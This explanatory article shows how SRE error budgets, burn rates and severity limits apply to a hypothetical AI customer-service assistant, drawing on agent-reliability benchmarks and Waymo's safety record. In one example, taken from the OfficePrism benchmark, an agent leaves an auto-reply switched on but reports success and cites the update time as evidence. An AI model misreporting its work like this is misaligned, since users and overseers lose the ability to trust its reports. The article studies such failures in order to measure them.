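# Error budgets and acceptable failure rates for machine learning systems in production

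## What an error budget is

An error budget is the amount of failure an organisation decides in advance to tolerate from a system over a stated period, together with what it will do once that amount runs out. The idea comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's way of running large online services, which began in 2003. Google described the method in a 2016 book, and much of the software industry has since adopted it. The failures in the book are mostly outages and slow responses, but a machine learning model can be up, respond quickly and still be wrong, so whoever deploys one also has to decide how much error to tolerate in its output.

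Suppose a hypothetical shop uses a language model as a customer-service assistant to answer questions and issue refunds, and it handles 100,000 cases a month. The shop's error budget is the rate of errors it will tolerate, which is 2% of cases for wrong handling and 0.1% for serious errors, such as a wrong payment.

### Why 100% is the wrong target

In Google's *Introduction* to SRE, Treynor Sloss calls 100% the wrong reliability target for "basically everything", with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. Users can't tell a web service that is up 99.999% of the time from one that never goes down, because the laptop, home Wi-Fi, internet provider and power grid between them and the service together work far less than 99.999% of the time. *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the same book, puts the typical background error rate of internet providers between 0.01% and 1%, so users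 can't distinguish service failures rarer than that from connection errors.

One more step of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before. The cost includes spare machines and the time of engineers who could have been building something else. In the chapter's example, a service with $1 million in revenue considers moving from 99.9% to 99.99% availability. The gain is 0.09% of revenue, or $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than $900. This calculation assumes that every request has the same value and that a failed request costs the company only the revenue from that request, which is reasonable for advertising but much less so for refunds.

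A reliability target also affects releases. Google's reliability engineers found that roughly 70% of outages follow from changes to a live system, so the surest way to avoid outages is to stop changing the system. *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter in Google's later companion workbook, argues that a team that reached 100% and wanted to stay there could never update its service, and its customers would eventually go elsewhere. Google therefore treats a target as a maximum as well as a minimum. A team that beats its target by a wide margin has probably passed up features it could have shipped or money it could have saved.

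### The terms and the arithmetic

A service level indicator (SLI) is the quantity a team measures, usually good events divided by valid events. Google Cloud's *SRE fundamentals* (2018) gives the example of a customer who releases a buggy mobile app and runs over quota. The provider may reasonably decide not to count the refused requests as valid events.

A service level objective (SLO) is the internal target for an indicator, for instance that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract with users that sets consequences, such as a rebate, for missing a target. People often confuse the two. Google's *Service Level Objectives* suggests asking what happens if the service misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an SLO. The same chapter advises keeping the internal target tighter than the one advertised to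 users, so that engineers have room to fix a problem before users see it.

The error budget is what lies between the objective and 100%. The burn rate, which Google's *Alerting on SLOs* uses to decide when to wake an engineer, measures how fast a service is using that budget up:

- error budget = 100% − SLO
- burn rate = observed failure rate ÷ budgeted failure rate
- time until the budget runs out = length of the period ÷ burn rate

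An availability objective of 99.9% leaves an error budget of 0.1%. Over thirty days, or 43,200 minutes, that allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. During a total outage, 100% of requests fail, which is 1,000 times the budgeted rate, so the burn rate is 1,000. Google usually counts requests instead of minutes, because a service spread around the world is nearly always up somewhere. With the same objective and 3 million requests in four weeks, the budget is 3,000 failures, and an outage that causes 1,500 of them uses half.

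The shop's assistant needs the second kind of counting, with a customer's case as the exposure unit, the thing that failures are counted against. A 2% budget on 100,000 cases a month allows 2,000 wrong cases. If 3% of cases actually go wrong, the burn rate is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, and a 30-day budget lasts 30 ÷ 1.5 = 20 days. The daily count gives the same result, since the assistant handles about 3,333 cases a day, gets about 100 of them wrong, and reaches 2,000 on day 20. If nobody intervenes, the month ends with 3,000 wrong cases, 1,000 over budget.

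| Burn rate | Failure rate, 99.9% service | Wrong cases, shop assistant | 30-day budget lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 30 days |
| 1.5 | 0.15% | 3% | 20 days |
| 2 | 0.2% | 4% | 15 days |
| 10 | 1% | 20% | 3 days |
| 50 | 5% | 100% | 14.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 100% | not possible | 43 minutes |

The bottom rows show that a loose budget limits the maximum burn rate. Even an assistant that got every case wrong could not exceed a burn rate of 50, so burn-rate alarm settings borrowed from a 99.9% web service need rethinking.

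### Settling who may ship

Google created the error budget as much to resolve a conflict between developers and operators as to solve a technical problem. Companies judge developers on how fast they ship and operators on whether the service stays up. In Treynor Sloss's account, operators respond by adding launch reviews, sometimes with a check for every problem that has ever caused an outage. Developers then avoid the reviews by making fewer changes that count as "launches" and more that count as "flag flips" or "incremental updates".

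With an error budget, the product's managers set the objective, a monitoring system measures performance against it, and releases continue while some budget remains. Operators no longer have to argue that a particular release feels risky. According to Google, developers ask for more testing of their own accord as the budget runs low, because using it up would stall their next launch. Network faults and data-centre failures also use up the budget, so everyone has a reason to care about them.

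*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) illustrates the agreed response with a fictional game service. If the service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. The team must work on reliability if its own bug was the cause, but may continue working on features if the cause was a company-wide network problem. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget requires a written investigation. Disagreements about the calculation go to the chief technology officer. People can still argue under a budget, but they argue about how to count, and mostly before the outage.

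The evidence in favour of error budgets is largely Google's account of its own practice. In that account, Treynor Sloss concedes that a product team might not accept a halt to releases for the rest of a quarter unless management mandates it, so the budget can be enforced only where somebody with authority has agreed to it beforehand. Google Cloud (2018) also warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up, and a run of broken releases almost inevitably follows when the freeze ends. Murphy (2022), who co-edited the 2016 book, is more sceptical in *What SRE Could Be*. He reports having seen a service use up its budget for the next twenty years, and he thinks nobody understands well what a team should do then. He would still keep the habit of deciding deliberately which failures to ignore.

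### When the failure is a wrong answer

Monitoring software detects an outage because a broken server returns an error code or returns nothing. *Implementing SLOs* uses the example of a mobile game whose availability indicator counts only responses with a server-error code as failures. Under that rule, a message from the shop's assistant that quotes the wrong refund counts as a success, so the assistant could mishandle every case for a month without using any of its error budget.

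Google's chapter on objectives lists correctness as a concern for all systems but calls it "usually not an SRE responsibility to meet", since it often depends on the data rather than the infrastructure. The workbook offers two ways to measure it. A team can feed in inputs with known correct outputs, or it can sample real outputs and check them by a separate, more resource-intensive method. For the assistant, that means test questions with agreed answers, or staff who reread a sample of finished cases. Either way, the observed 3% is an estimate. If reviewers read 500 cases and find 15 wrong, 3% is their best guess, but an assistant with a true error rate of 2%, exactly its budget, would produce a sample at least that bad about one time in twelve.

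Without such checks, a wrong output can go unnoticed for a long time. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a program that reduced the computing quota of services that seemed not to need it. In 2021 it received a faulty usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota that was far too small. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that a person could intervene, but no one was notified of the pending cut, which took effect and caused a significant outage. During those weeks the error was a silent failure, one that triggers no alarm and is discovered later through an audit, a complaint or the harm it causes.

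Customer complaints can help reveal failures. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes a Google system that groups user reports from support tickets, forums and social media. For many outages, engineers first got involved because of these reports. But a customer who receives too large a refund has little reason to complain, and the same is true of one who believes a wrong answer about the returns policy and keeps shoes they could have returned.

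Reviewers who see every case may still disagree about which ones are wrong. Murphy points out that an objective assumes every event is clearly a success or a failure, and that this assumption is shaky even for ordinary web servers. When a server returns "404 not found", it may be responding correctly to a mistyped address, or another part of the system may have generated a bad link. Conversations are harder to classify. Suppose the assistant refuses to take back a pair of opened headphones, and the written policy forbids such returns but staff usually make an exception. One reviewer marks the case correct and another marks it wrong. If the stricter reviewer fails one more case in every hundred, that adds 1,000 errors a month, half the shop's budget, even though the assistant's behavior hasn't changed.

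The other difficulty is that a budget that counts requests treats all errors alike, however much harm they do. Google defends this as a reasonable approximation for many services, but gives an example where it fails. In a contacts app, a profile picture that fails to load is a nuisance, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, engineers would be right to take the whole service offline until they have fixed it. The assistant's mistakes vary at least as widely, from giving a wrong closing time to sending a payment to a stranger's account, yet 2,000 of either would use up the same 2% budget. The shop therefore sets a separate limit of 0.1%, or 100 a month, for serious errors.

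For some losses, even a small allowance seems wrong. Falzone and Treynor Sloss, one of whom made the original case for error budgets, concede that the budgets suited products that were largely stateless web services (ones that keep no record between requests), but that Google's products can now cause losses that must never occur, including privacy breaches and data loss. They call these "error budgets of zero". Google has kept error budgets and added hazard analysis. Papapanagiotou and colleagues still describe objectives and error budgets as the industry standard, and *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a separate chapter on safety engineering.

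The argument against a 100% target applies only partly to models. Perfection is still too expensive, and a shop that insisted on it could never update its assistant. But while a poor home connection can hide a brief outage from a user, it doesn't hide a wrong refund, so the shop cannot base its tolerable error rate on what customers won't notice. Two older fields set their tolerable rates on a different basis.

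Functional safety is the engineering of control systems whose failure could injure people, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. Engineers decide how often they could accept a given injury, then calculate from that the failure rate that the protective system must stay below. The standards group these rates into four safety integrity levels.

A diagnostic test can miss a disease or raise a false alarm. Because these errors harm patients differently, researchers measure them separately, as sensitivity and specificity. In a well-designed trial, they set the lowest acceptable value of each before they see any results.

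## Deciding what counts as a failure

The numerator and denominator of the shop's 2% are still undefined. Someone has to decide what to count, what makes a case wrong, who judges it, and which errors fall under the stricter 0.1%. The dispute over the opened headphones showed how much depends on these choices.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* why this definition is hard to apply to AI agents. These are models that act through software tools, as the shop's assistant does when it issues a refund. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it's unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance everything users will ask of it, and the software and data around it keep changing.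 The definition is easier to apply in a single shop than across the whole field, because the shop has written policies and can limit what its assistant handles.

### The exposure unit

The shop counts cases, but the same assistant would have a different failure rate if the shop counted messages, actions or customers. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 simulated business tasks, in which the average retail task takes 4.4 actions. If one wrong action makes the whole case wrong, and errors are independent, an assistant that gets 2% of such cases wrong gets about 0.46% of its actions wrong. For travel bookings, which average 8.8 actions, the same 2% means about 0.23% of actions are wrong. So an assistant that a vendor advertises as getting 99.5% of actions right would get roughly 2% of the shop's cases wrong.

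Cases are a good unit for the shop to count because customers care whether their problem got solved. The shop must also define when a case ends. Suppose a customer writes again the next day because a promised refund never arrived. If the shop counts that message as a new case, the assistant's mistake increases the total number of cases and so lowers the failure rate. The shop should treat the second message as part of the first case.

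### The standard of correctness

What the assistant wrote is the easiest thing to check, but it's a poor guide to whether the task succeeded. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for office work, describes an agent that had to switch off an automatic email reply. The agent sent the word "False" as text where the software expected a true-or-false value. The software treats any non-empty text as true, so the reply stayed on. The agent then reported success and quoted the time of the update as evidence, so anyone who read only the conversation would have marked the task correct.

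Li and colleagues instead check the database, and pass an attempt only if it made every required change and no others. A refund on the right order therefore fails if the agent also altered another customer's record. Many of the failed attempts in their tests had ended without an error after a valid change to the records.

The final state of the database isn't enough either, because it can't show whether the agent disclosed protected information along the way, as *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated phone calls, points out. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered the booking reference. The caller was the account holder and nobody was harmed, but anyone who guessed a reference could have gained access the same way. The shop should count a skipped check like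 this as a failure, so its reviewers need the record of actions as well as the conversation and the database.

Reviewers also need a rulebook and practice using it. In a side study, Li and colleagues checked whether their simulated customers were making things up. Reviewers labelled 40 practice messages, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. Two reviewers then independently labelled 120 new messages, agreed on 114 (95%), and settled the other six by discussion. If the shop's reviewers also disagreed on 5% of cases, those disputes could still outweigh the 2% error rate it is trying to measure.

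Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, and an official answer key can contain errors. τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, came with 50 airline tasks, and researchers later found errors in 24 of them. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those 24, the agents' measured accuracy rose significantly. Many teams use a second model as the grader, which adds that model's own errors.

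### Refusals and hand-offs

If the shop counts only wrong actions as failures, an assistant that refuses every request will look safest because it never sends a wrong payment, but it will be useless. Some refusals are right, though. Rabanser and colleagues instruct their judge not to penalise an agent for declining a cancellation that the policy forbids. The shop can likewise mark refusals against the policy, as it does other answers.

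Handing a case to staff is harder to classify. The customer may get the right result a little later, and the shop pays for the time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) scores agents separately on tasks where they should go ahead, divert the work or stop. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, got 54% of the "go" tasks right at least once in three attempts, and none of the 18 "divert" tasks. The shop likewise needs to count needless hand-offs separately from missed ones.

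Hand-offs also affect the denominator. If the assistant passes 20,000 of its 100,000 cases to staff and gets 2,000 of the rest wrong, its error rate is 2% of all cases but 2.5% of the cases it finished. Either figure is defensible if the shop picks one before it sees the results.

### Severity classes

A severity class is a group of failures with similar consequences and its own limit. A team can instead weight all failures by severity and add them together. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) counts a critical failure as 3, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5, and allows a different weighted total for each type of use. This produces a single number, but it also makes six low failures equal to one critical failure. If a wrong closing time is low and a payment to a stranger is critical, the shop could make up for the payment by getting six more closing times right.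 Separate limits prevent this, which is a good reason to prefer them for anything involving money or personal data.

The shop could classify an error by the harm it did or by the harm similar errors can do. The actual harm is often unknown when a reviewer reads the case, and judging by it would excuse the skipped identity check. Even a plain wrong answer can be expensive. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

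The number of people affected matters too. Bajaj grades this on six levels, from a single request to the general public. If the assistant has the wrong deadline for returns, it will give that deadline to everyone who asks. A reviewer who sees one such case will call it minor, but the shop should class all the cases together as one serious incident.

### Groups that an average hides

In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of attempts and GPT-5.4 completed 65.4%, a difference within the margin of error. On travel bookings, however, Claude Opus 5 completed 50% and GPT-5.4 completed 68%, so the overall average would not help a hotel chain choose between them. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 69% of the retail attempts but 8% of the car insurance attempts.

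The same thing can happen with groups of customers. Suppose 5,000 of the shop's monthly cases are in Spanish, and the assistant gets 20% of those wrong but only 1% of the other 95,000. That makes 1,000 + 950 = 1,950 wrong cases, which is within the budget of 2,000 even though the assistant gets one in five Spanish cases wrong.

To find this out, the shop has to sample the group on purpose, since a random sample of 500 cases would include only about 25 in Spanish. It can't do this for every group, because reviewers' time is limited and the more groups it examines, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. It should name in advance a few groups where it has some reason to expect a difference.

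### A definition for the shop's assistant

| Question | The shop's rule |
|---|---|
| What is a case? | All messages and actions about one customer request. A customer who returns to the matter within 14 days reopens the same case. |
| Which cases count? | Every case in which the customer states a request, including those the assistant hands to staff. |
| What is a wrong case? (limit 2%) | The records lack a change that the policy requires or contain one that it doesn't allow; or the assistant told the customer something false about an order, a price or the policy; or it refused something the policy allows; or it kept a case that the policy reserves for staff. |
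| What is a serious error? (limit 0.1%) | The assistant paid the wrong amount or the wrong person, cancelled or changed an order without the customer's consent, or skipped an identity check, even if no harm followed. |
| What has no budget? | Showing one customer's personal data to another. A single case triggers a response (a hard limit). |
| What about needless hand-offs? | The shop counts them separately, outside the 2%. |
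| Who judges? | Two reviewers, working separately from the written policy in force on the day. A third settles disagreements. |
| What does the shop also count separately? | Refunds, order changes and questions; each language. |

A case with several errors counts once, in the most serious class that applies, and serious errors also count towards the 2%. Under these rules, refusing to take back the opened headphones is correct because the written policy forbids such returns. If the managers dislike that result, they should write an exception into the policy. Some results will still look odd, such as a refund that is ten cents short counting as a serious error unless the shop adds a minimum amount.

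### Different failures at the same rate

Two assistants can have the same error rate under this definition and still differ in ways that matter to the shop. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of their research for general readers, says that accuracy is about how often an agent fails, while reliability is about the nature of the failures. Their study divides reliability into four dimensions, taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measures them with twelve metrics.

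| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal accuracy |
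| | Environment | The same, when data formats and field names change |
| | Wording | The same, when the user phrases the request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence |
| | Discrimination | Whether it states higher confidence on tasks it gets right |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination combined, from the squared gap between confidence and result |
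| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are when they happen |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted each task five times. They also rephrased the instructions, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed data formats, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

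Outcome consistency has a simple formula:

- outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at the task

With five runs, a task's consistency score is 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Take two assistants that each handle 60% of attempts correctly. One always succeeds at six kinds of request out of ten and always fails at the other four, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds in three runs out of five on every kind of request, so its consistency is 0.04, and two customers with identical refund claims may get opposite answers. Both would use up an error budget at the same rate. But a shop using the first assistant could eliminate its errors by sending the four kinds of request it fails at to staff. This wouldn't work for the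 second assistant, because it fails some of the time on every kind of request.

Researchers often report two other figures from repeated runs: how often an agent succeeds at least once in k tries (pass@k), and how often it succeeds in all k (pass^k). Suppose an agent succeeds in three runs out of five, and k is 2. The five runs make ten possible pairs. Nine of those contain at least one success and three contain two, so the estimates are 90% and 30%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general formulas for n runs with c successes, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

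- at least one success = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)
- success every time = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

These estimates assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. A test system can reset its database between attempts, but a shop can't reset after sending a refund to the wrong account. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is useful when someone can pick out the good attempt, for example by running several versions of a program. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that a large gap between the success rates for one attempt and for several reveals solutions the model can find but doesn't find consistently. Pass@k is nearly irrelevant to the shop because a customer gets only one attempt.

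Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times and included some newer models than Rabanser and colleagues did. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks. With the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about three tasks in 10,000, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, succeeded in 51.7% of single attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so its failures are spread across most of the tasks. The simulated customers varied their wording between attempts, as real ones would, but were always cooperative.

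Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that accuracy has risen much faster than reliability. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, lists accuracies from 17% to 80% and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent has a consistency of 0.80, largely because it keeps failing the same tasks. (The preprint gave lower consistency scores. Its formula reduced every task with mixed results to zero, and the team has since corrected it.)

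Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but several did much worse on GAIA when the researchers reworded questions with typing errors and abbreviations, which is how many customers write. The newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. On the customer-service tasks, though, most models' stated confidence didn't indicate which tasks they had got right, so the shop couldn't rely on the assistant to flag doubtful cases. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

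The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still score well. They treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. The dashboard's numbers support this decision. Its safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, so the second-ranked agent, which broke a rule in 6% of tasks, gets 0.97. In the shop, 6% would be 6,000 cases a month. If safety made up a quarter of the average, every one of the 15 agents would get a higher overall score.

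The researchers list several limitations. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one software framework per benchmark. A language model judged the safety violations. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool ought to vary its answers. The researchers also set the models' randomness to zero wherever they could, which may make agents look more reliable than in normal use. The comparison between accuracy and reliability also needs some care, because most models already scored near the maximum for handling faults and changed data formats, so part of the reliability average had little room to rise. The finding that agents with similar accuracy fail in different ways doesn't depend on that comparison and is more useful for setting an error budget.

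### Failures that nobody notices

A failure counts against the error budget only if someone detects it. Bajaj collected 36 publicly documented incidents and classed 19 (53%) as silent, meaning that people found out only weeks or months later. Eight of the 13 failures in the safety and compliance category, which includes leaked personal data and invented legal citations, were silent, but none of the four infrastructure failures were.

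The 53% figure is much less certain. Five of the 19 were failures of the measuring system, which Bajaj's scheme treats as silent by definition. Without that class, the share is 14 out of 31, or 45%. The incidents come from court documents, regulators' files, research papers, company reports and the press. These records omit errors that nobody noticed, which lowers the figure, and rarely include errors that an alarm caught and an engineer quickly fixed, which raises it. We can't tell from the data which effect is larger. The sources also include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which wasn't a machine learning system.

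Bajaj labelled all the incidents. A second annotator checked the failure class of 20 of them and agreed with Bajaj on all 20, but did not check whether the incidents were silent.

Silent failures make up a large part of the incidents that become public, but the shop can't assume that half of its own errors go unseen. It can measure the silent share by reviewing a random sample of cases. If reviewers find 15 errors in a sample of 500, and the shop's alarms had flagged three of them, the other 12 were silent.

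## Choosing the tolerable rate

The shop still has to justify its limits of 2% and 0.1%. An organisation can start from the rate its system already achieves, what errors cost, how often people make the same errors, the most harm anyone should have to accept, or a published table of risk classes. Under invented but plausible assumptions, these starting points give the shop very different limits.

| Starting point | What the shop looks at | Resulting limit |
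|---|---|---|
| Rate already achieved | The assistant got 1.8% of cases wrong in its first three months | About 2% |
| Cost of errors | The error rate at which the assistant costs as much as staff | 2.5% |
| Comparison with people | Staff get 1% of the same cases wrong | 1% |
| Ceiling on harm | Managers accept at most 100 serious errors a month | 0.1%, for serious errors only |
| Risk classes | Bajaj's limit for customer-facing systems | 0.5%, if every error is of medium severity |

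The limits for all wrong cases differ by a factor of five, so choosing the method matters at least as much as measuring carefully.

### The rate already achieved

The easiest method is to measure the assistant's current error rate and round it up. If the assistant gets 1.8% of cases wrong over three months, for example, the shop sets the limit at 2%. The shop knows it can meet this limit, and the method works well as an alarm for deterioration because the burn rate will rise above 1 if the assistant gets worse.

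Basing the budget on the error rate in the first months gives the shop no reason to think that 1.8% is acceptable. If the assistant had got 6% of cases wrong, the same reasoning would have led to a budget of 6% or 7%. Some of the early errors may also have causes that are easy to fix, such as a wrong returns deadline in the assistant's instructions, and the budget would allow for them anyway.

When a system's failure rate plateaus, further improvement will be slow, and teams are tempted to accept the current rate even though users may still find it intolerable. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives figures for a command-and-control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to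 appear first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them helps less. These figures come from conventional software, whereas a new version of a machine learning model can improve suddenly or get worse at something it used to do well.

When Google sets targets for its own services, it considers what users expect, what competitors offer and whether people pay for the service, as well as past performance. For its workplace applications it might promise 99.9% availability, because an outage also stops work at the businesses that depend on them. When it bought YouTube in 2006, it chose a lower target because the site was still changing and new features mattered more.

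### The cost of errors

Suppose an employee costs the shop $5 per case and gets 1% of cases wrong. The assistant costs $0.50 per case, and an error by either costs $300.

- cost per case with staff = $5 + 1% × $300 = $8
- cost per case with the assistant = $0.50 + error rate × $300
- break-even error rate = ($8 − $0.50) ÷ $300 = 2.5%

At its budgeted 2%, the assistant costs $6.50 a case including errors. That saves the shop $1.50 a case, or $150,000 a month.

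The same formula can be written another way:

- break-even error rate = staff error rate + saving in handling cost ÷ cost of an error = 1% + $4.50 ÷ $300 = 2.5%

This method therefore allows the assistant a higher error rate than staff whenever it costs less to run. The limit falls as the cost of an error rises. If an error cost $30, the assistant could get 16% of cases wrong and still break even. At $3,000 an error, the limit would be 1.15%.

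The method requires the shop to put a price on its mistakes, and anyone who disagrees with the result can see which assumption to dispute. But 2.5% is a poor target, because at that rate the shop gains nothing by using the assistant. It's more useful to know what an improvement is worth. Cutting the error rate by 0.1 percentage points prevents 100 errors a month, which saves $30,000, so any change that does this is worth making if it costs less than that, even when the assistant is already within its error budget.

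The $300 is an average, and it can change while the error rate stays the same. Suppose the assistant makes 2,000 errors a month, of which 100 are serious and cost $4,000 each, while the other 1,900 cost about $105 each. Together they cost about $600,000, or $300 an error. If serious errors doubled to 200 and the number of errors stayed at 2,000, they would cost about $989,000. The assistant would then cost about $10.40 a case, more than staff, even though its error rate was still 2%. This is another reason for the shop to have a separate limit for serious errors.

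### Who bears the extra errors

At the break-even rate, the assistant gets 2,500 cases a month wrong where staff would get 1,000 wrong. The 1,500 extra errors cost $450,000, which is what the shop saves on handling. The break-even rate is the same whether the shop or its customers pay for the errors. If the shop pays for all of them, it is no better or worse off. If the customers pay, the shop gains $450,000 a month, and 1,500 people lose $300 each.

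The cost of an error has to include everyone's losses, because the shop could also get a higher limit by leaving out its customers' losses. If the shop bears only $100 of the $300, counting only its own losses gives a break-even rate of 5.5%.

Compensation solves part of the problem, but the shop can compensate only for errors that somebody finds. Many customers won't notice theirs, and the Air Canada passenger had to go to a tribunal to get his money.

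Some customers would accept an assistant that makes more mistakes in return for lower prices or faster answers, but they can't agree to a risk they don't know about. The shop would have a reasonable case for 2%, twice its staff's error rate, if it told customers they were dealing with software, let anyone ask for a person, and fully compensated customers for the errors its reviewers found. A benefits office would have a much weaker case, since applicants can't take their claim to a competitor.

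### Comparison with people

Another approach is to require that a new system be at least as good as the one it replaces. People already live with the risks of the existing system, so a replacement that meets this condition shouldn't leave them worse off overall. Engineers who work on automated vehicles use a version of this principle called positive risk balance.

According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), a United Nations regulation and a European Union regulation both use human driving as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties the comparison to the vehicle's operational design domain, the stated conditions and uses for which its performance has been shown. The review finds it unclear how either regulation would deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

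Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles. It estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles in the same areas, so its cars had 82% fewer. By the same comparison, they had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

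The injury crash rate for human drivers is harder to establish than the rate for Waymo's cars. Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, its cars would still have about three quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Location affects the human rate more than the correction does. The rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet with a rate of 3 would have less than half the human rate in San Francisco but about 50% more than the human rate in Phoenix.

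A human benchmark also depends on which drivers it includes. The average crash rate includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In other research, Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. But nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so the company can't calculate a crash rate for them.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general result. The researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin,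 where the sample was small. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other companies because those companies don't publish how many miles their cars drive.

The shop faces the same difficulties on a smaller scale. If its 1% error rate for staff comes from complaints and its rate for the assistant comes from reviewers, it is counting only the staff errors that customers noticed but nearly all of the assistant's. Reviewers should read a sample of both under the same rules, without knowing who handled each case. The cases must also be similar, because the staff's error rate will rise once the assistant starts passing them difficult cases, even if they work as carefully as before.

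Basing the tolerable rate on human performance can also set it too high. If staff got 10% of cases wrong, an assistant that matched them would still be bad. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) reports that Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, considers human drivers a reasonable starting point but thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. Reimer adds that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so a record covering several years may not describe the current version.

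Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in support of early deployment. In RAND's model, immediately introducing self-driving cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is strong when the new system is better in every important respect, but a lower crash rate doesn't show that it is.

### Failures that a good average does not excuse

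On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, although Sataua reports that the company said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

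Waymo's 82% figure comes from a comparison that covers only surface streets, so it is consistent with California's freeway ban. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, so its record on city streets can't show how safe its cars are on freeways.

A good freeway record might not have changed the decision either. Crash rates count collisions and injuries, so they don't include a car that drives past road workers without hitting anyone. The shop's rules address the same problem by counting a skipped identity check as a serious error even when no harm follows. Three cars entering the same closure also suggests a shared fault that could recur at other closures, whereas one driver's distraction usually doesn't affect how other drivers behave. The road workers also hadn't chosen to take the risk, as a passenger does.

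A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* gave a narrower reason, "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions, but the cars kept entering such zones. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

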